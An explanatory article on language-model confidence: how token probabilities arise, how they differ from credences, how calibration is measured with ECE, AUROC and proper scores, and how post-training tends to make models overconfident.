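# Language-model confidence: calibration, token probabilities and degrees of belief

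## How a language model produces probabilities, and what a credence is

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Yes" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training. They compute these probabilities at every step and also reply when asked how sure they are, so researchers have several numbers that look like measures of confidence. Engineers want to use these numbers to decide when to trust an answer. Philosophers and some engineers also ask whether any of these numbers is a credence, which is a degree of belief, such as a person has when she is fairly sure of something.

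### From text to probabilities

Suppose someone types "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" The software splits the question into tokens and looks each one up in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list. This list typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to the mathematical review *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). Each entry has a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The tokens' vectors then pass through the transformer, a stack of layers in which the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions. By the last layer, the vector at the question mark depends on "Fincher", "direct" and the film's title.

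A final step turns that one vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the token's logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

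Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The exponential makes every result positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. With an invented vocabulary of three tokens and invented logits of 4, 2 and 1, the sum looks like this:

| Token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Probably | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| No | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
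| Total | | 64.71 | 1.000 |

These are the values at temperature 1, which leaves the logits as they are. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities the same. The gap of 2 between "Yes" and "Probably" makes "Yes" $e^2$, or about 7.39, times as probable.

### What the training rewards

Developers first train a model on between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's estimate. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total score. The model in the example scores ln 0.844, or −0.17, if the next token is "Yes", and −3.17 if it is "No".

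Because the score is logarithmic, training pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. Suppose passages like this one continue with "Yes" 70% of the time, "Probably" 20% and "No" 10%. The probabilities in the table would score −0.87 per token on average, while probabilities of exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would score −0.80, the highest possible average. These are frequencies of what people write, so if most writers credited the film to the wrong director, a model would score best by favouring the wrong name. But much of what people write about films is true, and a model with no information about films will predict it badly.

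To produce text, the software draws one token at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024), the main philosophical paper on the subject, uses the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David". The model then runs on the question plus "David", and the next draw may give "Fincher".

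A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so given a quiz question, it may well carry on with more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that this is still next-token training, but on a smaller and better set of texts. Preference tuning raises the probability of replies that human raters like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does the same for replies that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sums up the difference between the last two methods as whether a learned model of human taste or a program scores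 the replies.

The last two methods change what the probabilities are for. Krishnamurthy shows that most methods of this kind solve versions of one problem, which is to maximize reward $R$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. For a one-token reply, this adds $R/\beta$ to its logit. Suppose the raters dislike hedging, so "Probably" gets a reward of −1 and the other two tokens get 0, with $\beta$ at 1. The logits become 4, 1 and 1, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.844 to 0.909. This increase comes entirely from the raters' taste in prose, since the model has received no new information about Fincher.

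### Answers that come after a long working

Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The probability of the answer token then depends on the point in the reasoning at which it is measured. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer immediately and recorded the probability of its top choice. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics, that probability was mostly close to either its value with no reasoning or its value with the full reasoning. The largest jump from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They excluded runs in which the model was right without any reasoning, and those in which the reasoning added less than 0.5 to its confidence in the correct answer, so the result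 concerns hard questions and is probably a poor guide to simple factual ones, such as who directed a famous film.

A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. The models reasoned and answered, then did so again with everything they had already written still in the context. The first answer had a probability clearly below 1. From the second round on, the answer tokens had probabilities close to 1, although the models had received no new information about the picture.

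Suppose a reasoning model's working favours Fincher in 80% of runs, after which "Yes" has a probability of 0.99, and favours somebody else in the other 20%, after which "Yes" has a probability of 0.02. In any single run, "Yes" looks either nearly certain or very unlikely, but its probability over all runs is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.80. The uncertainty comes from which working the model happens to write, so measuring confidence by the answer token's probability in a single run doesn't show it.

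### Three signals that researchers read as confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 ways to get a confidence score out of a language model and sorts them into three families, which are much the same as the three that Keeling and Street describe.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token or tokens that make up its answer. In the running example, the answer is "Yes" and the token confidence is 0.844. When an answer has several tokens, researchers multiply their probabilities. If "David" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", the whole answer has a probability of 0.855. Long answers tend to have small products just because they contain more tokens, so many researchers correct for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain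 in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. For two tokens this is the square root, which gives 0.925, so the token confidence depends on whether the researcher makes this correction.

One form of token confidence comes from having the model judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its answer attached. The prompt asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and they took the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). For the proposed answer that Fincher directed Fight Club, P(True) might be 0.91, compared with 0.844 for "Yes". P(True) is the probability of a token and is not read from the model's reply, so whatever holds for token probabilities in general also holds for P(True).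 Some works, including *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), nevertheless group it with methods that ask a model about its confidence.

Sample frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 runs, for a score of 0.6. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same, since "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" name the same director in different words. Keeling and Street contrast a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs with one that names him in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25. Researchers would assign the first model a confidence of about 95% in Fincher and the second about 40%.

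When a model gives a one-token answer without reasoning first, sample frequency is a noisy estimate of token confidence. A hundred runs of the running example should give about 84 "Yes" answers, and anything from 77 to 91 would be unremarkable. The two measures differ when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning model described above would have a token confidence of 0.99 in most runs but a sample frequency of about 0.80.

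Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. For example, a model might answer "95%" when asked "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a variant in which the model lists several guesses with a probability for each, and notes that such methods also work on models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Token probabilities are often unavailable. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who wanted them from GPT-5 series models quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

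A model's stated confidence is sampled text. If the model gives "95" a probability of 0.5, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "99" a probability of 0.2, one user may see 95 and the next 90. For this reason, Keeling and Street object to treating any single report as a direct reading of what the model believes.

For one film, a model might have a token confidence of 0.844, a P(True) of 0.91, "Yes" answers in 81 of 100 runs and a stated confidence of 95%, though most users see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, and that one can be accurate in a model where another is not.

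### What a credence is

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A proposition is what a sentence asserts. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was Fincher" are different strings of tokens that assert the same proposition, so somebody who understands both sentences has one credence in it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence. Keeling and Street think the research on language models fits the view that a credence is a real mental state that, together with what a person wants, explains what she does. For example, someone who has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella.

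A credence measures how sure someone is of something. It is easy to confuse with full belief and with belief about chances, but a lottery shows how the three differ. Suppose Maria has one ticket out of 1,000 in a fair draw. Her credence that the ticket will lose is 0.999. She may still not fully believe that it will lose, because if she did, she would have no reason to keep it. She does fully believe that its chance of losing is 999 in 1,000, which is a belief about a chance. Once the draw has been held, the outcome is no longer a matter of chance, and Maria knows this. But if she hasn't heard the result, her credence that the ticket lost is still 0.999, because she is no surer than before.

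Fight Club came out in 1999, and who directed it is no longer a matter of chance, just as a lottery's result is settled after the draw. The 0.844 in the running example is the chance that the software draws the token "Yes". Calling it the model's credence that Fincher directed the film requires further justification, because softmax does not establish that the chance of printing a word is also a degree of belief about a director.

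### Two questions

Kadavath and colleagues write in passing that if the model does better than chance at telling true answers from false ones, P(True) "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". This combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the numbers match accuracy, so that answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. This match is called calibration, and anyone with a list of questions and an answer key can check it. The second is whether any of the numbers is a degree of belief.

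Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a predictor which always gives a confidence of 0.7, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. A quiz program like this would print "70% sure" whether it was naming the director of Fight Club or the film's third camera assistant, and would still print it after being shown the credits. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but there is no reason to think that it believes anything to degree 0.7. A person can also have real credences and be poorly calibrated, as when a quiz contestant is sincerely 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time.

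Language models are harder to judge than the quiz program, because their numbers vary from question to question. But Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be well calibrated simply because it imitates a person who is.

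## How calibration is defined and measured

To check calibration, a researcher needs two things for every question on a list: the model's confidence in its answer, and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The confidence can be a token confidence, a sample frequency or a stated confidence, since the mathematics is the same for all of them. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of reasoning models, gives the standard definition:

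$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This must hold for every value of $c$ that the model gives, including low ones, so 30% of the answers with a confidence of 0.3 should be right.

Calibration is defined over groups of answers. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.844 on the Fincher question is either right or wrong, and that one result can't show whether 0.844 was a good estimate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration also depends on the set of questions. A calibrated model would look badly overconfident if it were scored only on the questions it got wrong, even though its confidence in each answer hadn't changed.

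### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. A reliability diagram plots confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), are both below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

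Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The gaps in the example are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

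### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose another forecaster answers ten questions, says 0.6 every time and is right six times. Her ECE is 0, so she is perfectly calibrated, like the quiz program that always printed "70% sure", but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero on any set of questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that weather forecasts which just repeat the historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be of much use.

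Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains. The first model has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. Another 10 are ties, and in the last 2 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. For the constant forecaster all 24 pairs are ties, so her AUROC is 0.5, the same as random confidences would get on average.

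AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the first model had given confidences of 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, its ECE would have been 0 and its AUROC still 0.71. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports high ECE together with strong discrimination in several open models. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because a rule fitted on other questions can adjust the confidences to match accuracy. Such a rule cannot improve the constant forecaster's discrimination, because its adjusted confidences would still all be the same.

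### Scores that reward honest reports

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared errors for the first model's ten answers add up to 2.25, so its Brier score, which is their average, is 0.225.

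The log score uses the logarithm instead. A right answer given with confidence $c$ costs $-\ln c$, and a wrong one costs $-\ln(1-c)$. This is the score from pre-training with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. On both scores the overconfident model does slightly better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster:

| Measure | Overconfident model | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
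| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.649 | 0.673 |

The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they penalize extreme confidence. A wrong answer given with 0.999 confidence receives a Brier score of 0.998 and a log score of 6.91. The Brier score for an answer is never more than 1, but the log score for a wrong answer given with a confidence of exactly 1 is infinite, and a single such answer makes a model's average log score infinite.

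Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery define a proper score as one on which a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting what she really believes. If any other report would do worse, the score is strictly proper, as these two are. Suppose a quiz contestant has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed Fight Club and reports a confidence of $r$. Her expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = 0.21 + (r-0.7)^2$$

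An honest report of 0.7 gives 0.21, and a report of either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. On the log score she can expect 0.61 if she reports 0.7 and 0.76 if she reports 0.9. (This tells someone with a credence what to report. It doesn't show that whatever does well on the score has one.)

Squaring the gap is essential here. If the penalty were the plain gap between confidence and outcome, a forecaster whose confidence is 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so she should exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery make a similar point about forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. ECE isn't proper either. A forecaster could get a perfect ECE by reporting her average accuracy every time, so she would gain nothing on it by showing that she can tell easy questions from hard ones.

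In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Let $a_k$ be the accuracy of the answers given with confidence $c_k$, and $\bar a$ the accuracy of all the answers together:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

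Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so changing the confidences cannot reduce it. The first model's score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Its overconfidence worsens the score by 0.025, but separating more accurate answers from less accurate ones improves it by 0.04. The constant forecaster's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

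In Siegert's derivation, the calibration error is the amount by which the Brier score falls when each confidence is replaced with the accuracy of its group. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, which lowers the score from 0.225 to 0.20, so the calibration error is 0.025. The resolution is the difference between 0.20 and the constant forecaster's score of 0.24, which is 0.04. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores split in the same way.

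The split matters because ECE and the Brier score can rank the same signals in opposite orders. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, using 842 test questions and models from the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It was also worse at finding errors, with half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). After recalibration, the stated confidences stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much as the constant forecaster's do.

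### Where ECE goes wrong

In the ten-answer example, each bin held a single confidence value. Real confidences are more spread out, so researchers have to choose the bin boundaries. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that 15 bins of equal width was the most popular choice, while *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses 10. The number of bins can change a comparison. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. With 15 bins, the probe's ECE was 0.050, clearly worse than the 0.037 for stated confidence. With 10 bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.034 and 0.033.

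Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.6, of which four are right, and five at 0.8, of which three are right. It is underconfident by 0.2 on the first group and overconfident by 0.2 on the second, so its ECE should be 0.2. But if a single bin covers 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it.

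Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one holds few answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 0.8 confidence will often get more or fewer than eight right, and ECE counts the difference as error in either direction. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.10 with ten answers in the bin and about 0.01 with a thousand. The original example has only five answers in each bin, and with so few, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.14. The 0.15 calculated above is therefore almost no evidence that the model is overconfident.

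Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time. The estimated ECE was regularly large, even though the true error was zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Wide bins lower the estimate and narrow bins raise it, so a published ECE can be too low or too high. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that more answers improve the estimate, provided that their number grows faster than the number of bins. Bins that each hold the same number of answers also give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

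The bias can lead to bad decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, then compared each choice with the one based on curves fitted to the data. Standard ECE led to the same choice for three of the ten classifiers. Their own version of ECE, which uses as many equally filled bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, led to the same choice for seven.

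Newer methods avoid bins. Nakkiran and colleagues use SmoothECE, which averages over answers with nearby confidences, so no answer's effect depends on which side of a boundary it falls. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use an approach close to Siegert's derivation. They use some of the answers to fit a function that recalibrates the model, then measure how much it improves a suitable proper score on the rest. An imperfect function misses some of the possible improvement, so on average the method gives a lower bound on the true error. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so a lower bound may be more honest to report.

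Even with a better estimator, ECE isn't comparable between easy and hard questions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model can get a low ECE simply by being highly confident in every answer. A model that assigns 0.99 confidence to every answer and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 0.02. With the same confidence on questions it gets right 40% of the time, its ECE would be 0.59.

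For these reasons, recent papers on calibration often report the Brier score or a measure of discrimination alongside ECE. Model developers mostly report none of these. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documents for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included them in 2023. They call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

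### Tokens, answer options and meanings

Using any of these measures requires deciding what the confidence applies to. For a pre-trained model, the most direct choice is the next token. Each position in a text then tests the model's calibration. If the model is calibrated, tokens it gives a probability of 0.3 come next 30% of the time. Predictions are scored against the token that actually appears in the text, whether or not what the text says is true.

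In a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are single tokens, so the probability of a token is also the model's confidence in an answer. But the answer key lists the true answers, which can differ from what people write. A model that matched its training text perfectly could therefore be 70% confident and wrong every time on a quiz of questions that people often get wrong.

Calibration is harder to measure for free-text answers, because many strings share a meaning. Suppose a model asked who directed Fight Club replies "David Fincher" with probability 0.4, "Fincher" with 0.3 and "It was Fincher" with 0.1. All three replies give the same answer, so its probability is 0.8. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, using text-matching rules for some tasks and another language model for others. They took the share of replies in the largest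 group as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the reference answer.

This is a form of sample frequency, and the result can change with how the answers are grouped. In the running example, counting "Probably" as a yes raises the confidence in that answer from 0.844 to 0.958.

Calibration over next tokens doesn't guarantee calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues tested pre-trained models, which earlier studies had found to be well calibrated on next tokens. When these models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, they were underconfident about their final answers. The most common answer across repeated runs was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the runs reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 runs end in the same number, the confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy on such questions may be close to 1. Part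 of the gap arises because the accuracy is measured on the majority answer instead of on single runs. If the majority answer is right, a single run on that question would be right only 60% of the time, so 0.6 is a reasonable confidence for one run but too low for the majority answer.

The same models were well calibrated over meanings when they answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what training can correct. If a model can predict, before its first token, how its replies will divide among the possible answers, training can adjust that division to match the text. A model that has yet to work through a problem usually can't make this prediction. Their case relies on the earlier studies for next-token calibration, because they measured only calibration over meanings.

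### Answers that make many claims

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of David Fincher and gets 20 claims, of which 18 are true. The reply as a whole is neither right nor wrong. If a grader counted a reply as right only when every claim was true, even a very reliable model would usually fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%. A single confidence for the whole reply would also not show the user which two claims to doubt.

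Grading each claim separately is more informative, but it requires deciding what counts as one claim. "Fincher directed Fight Club in 1999" could be one claim or two, and padding a reply with safe statements would inflate its accuracy score. Each claim also needs its own confidence. Multiplying the token probabilities in a sentence doesn't give this, because the product falls whenever the model could have worded the same fact differently. The claims also aren't independent. A model that mixes up two directors may get five films wrong at once, so 20 claims in one reply are weaker evidence about calibration than answers to 20 separate questions.

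Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition for open-ended answers. One way to work without a definition of correctness is to grade quality on a scale instead of judging each answer right or wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rank-calibration error, which tests whether replies with higher uncertainty tend to get worse scores on measures such as ROUGE, which is based on overlap with a reference text. But this checks only whether the replies are in the right order, so even with a perfect result, the user wouldn't know how many of the 20 claims about Fincher to expect to be true.

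## How well token probabilities match accuracy, before and after post-training

Pre-trained language models are often well calibrated, even though nobody trains them to be. The usual explanation is that miscalibration lowers a model's log score. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7 at a million positions in a text, but that token comes next at only 60% of them. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 at these positions, and raising the other tokens' probabilities in proportion, would improve the average log score by 0.023 per token. Because this correction is simple and training adjusts the parameters to improve the score, a well-trained model should have few such errors left.

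### When a good score implies calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) made this argument exact for yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment to its probabilities, based only on their original values, improves its expected result on a strictly proper score. If 70% of the cases with a probability of 0.7 turn out to be "yes", then 0.7 is already the best probability for that group, because the score is proper. If only 60% do, changing 0.7 to 0.6 improves the score.

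A predictor doesn't have to be good to pass this test. The constant forecaster passes because a rule whose only input is her forecast of 0.6 can't separate her easy questions from her hard ones.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only adjustments that give similar confidences similar corrections, and it measures calibration error without bins. If no allowed adjustment of the logits improves the average log score by more than 0.0002, this calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, no allowed adjustment can improve its score by much.

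Training on a proper score calibrates a model only if the model can express the necessary adjustments. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data, optimizes the log score but can still be badly miscalibrated. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the cases have outcome 0 and inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. For inputs between −1 and 1, the outcome is 1 half the time, but the best-fitting curve gives a probability close to 0.8 at an input of 0.9. Lowering that probability to 0.5 would improve the score, but the curve would no longer be S-shaped.

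The log score must also be good on new data. Developers of older image classifiers often kept training after the score on new images started getting worse, because they cared about how many images the classifier got right. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some of those classifiers were severely overconfident. Developers of language models watch the score on new text and stop before it gets worse.

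The theorem's application to real networks is less certain. A large neural network could make a simple adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect that training has usually produced any worthwhile adjustment. They have not proved this for real training runs, and they call one version of the idea "informal and speculative".

### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far would explain calibration on the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues ask when a model will also be calibrated over what its answers mean. In the earlier example, three wordings with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 gave a confidence of 0.8 in Fincher. Suppose that on all the questions where the model's top answer has a confidence of 0.8, that answer is right only 70% of the time. The correction is to scale down every reply that gives the top answer:

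$$p'(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if reply } z \text{ gives the top answer} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = -0.54$, the three probabilities fall to 0.35, 0.26 and 0.09, which sum to 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, however replies are grouped, a model is calibrated over the groups if and only if no correction of this form improves its log score.

A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all the Fincher replies less likely, it has to change the probabilities of "David" and "It" at the first token, by amounts that depend on how often each leads to Fincher. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit could make these changes if the model already had the probability that each first token leads to Fincher. Their condition for calibration over meanings is therefore that the model can predict, from the question alone,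 how its replies will divide among the possible answers. It doesn't need to know which answer is right.

The condition predicts that pre-trained models should be calibrated when they answer immediately but may not be when they reason first. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, because the proof depends on the log score.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt began with five examples in the desired style: a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning.

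Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference. Some models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A model that knows little about films can still be calibrated if, when asked who directed one, its sampled answers are spread over many names. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but they measured the probabilities of the option letters.

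Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five pre-trained Qwen2.5 models to state the model's eventual answer immediately, giving each answer as often as the model did when sampled. On school mathematics, the models whose answers the add-on could predict well were also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both worst when the models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiment covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one set of problems.

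The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, where the usual answer in human writing is often false. The theory also covers only the model's most common answer to a question. Keeling and Street describe a model that names one director in 40% of its runs, a second in 35% and a third in 25%. The theory gives a reason to expect that top answers with a frequency of 40% are right about 40% of the time, but no reason to expect the second and third answers to be right as often as the model gives them. Calibrating every answer at once would take too many separate corrections for training to find.

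### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training usually makes calibration worse. The best-known early example is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pre-training but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had reported a similar decline after training on human preferences.

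Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in sample frequencies. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. But when post-trained models reasoned before answering, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which helps show which part of post-training is responsible for miscalibration. One was only pre-trained, one was also instruction-tuned, and one had instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The other two, which had been trained only on the log score, were better calibrated. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they write that "instruction-tuning procedures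 systematically break this calibration", which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

Reward training tends to concentrate probability because the expected reward is a plain average. Suppose a model meets many questions like the Fincher one, which it can't tell apart, and "Yes" is right for 70% of them. It answers "Yes" with probability $q$ and "No" otherwise, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Its expected reward is

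$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The model's average reward per question rises until $q = 1$. It is 0.58 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.70 at $q = 1$, whereas the log score would be best at $q = 0.7$. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same point about reward training in general, which in practice can put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down. With the expected reward as $R$ in the earlier formula, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.7 to only 0.78 if the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, but to 0.992 if $\beta$ is 0.1. "Yes" is still right 70% of the time, so at 0.992 the model is overconfident by almost 0.3.

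A rise in confidence after reward training can be justified, since a reward can carry information about which answers are right. That formula multiplies the old probabilities by a factor and rescales them, as Bayes' rule does. In Bayes' rule, the factor is how well each possibility fits the new evidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that reward training with a penalty becomes a proper Bayesian update if the reward is calibrated. Ordinary rewards aren't. According to the same paper, language models that grade other models' answers are "badly overconfident" when researchers read the grade from the token probabilities.

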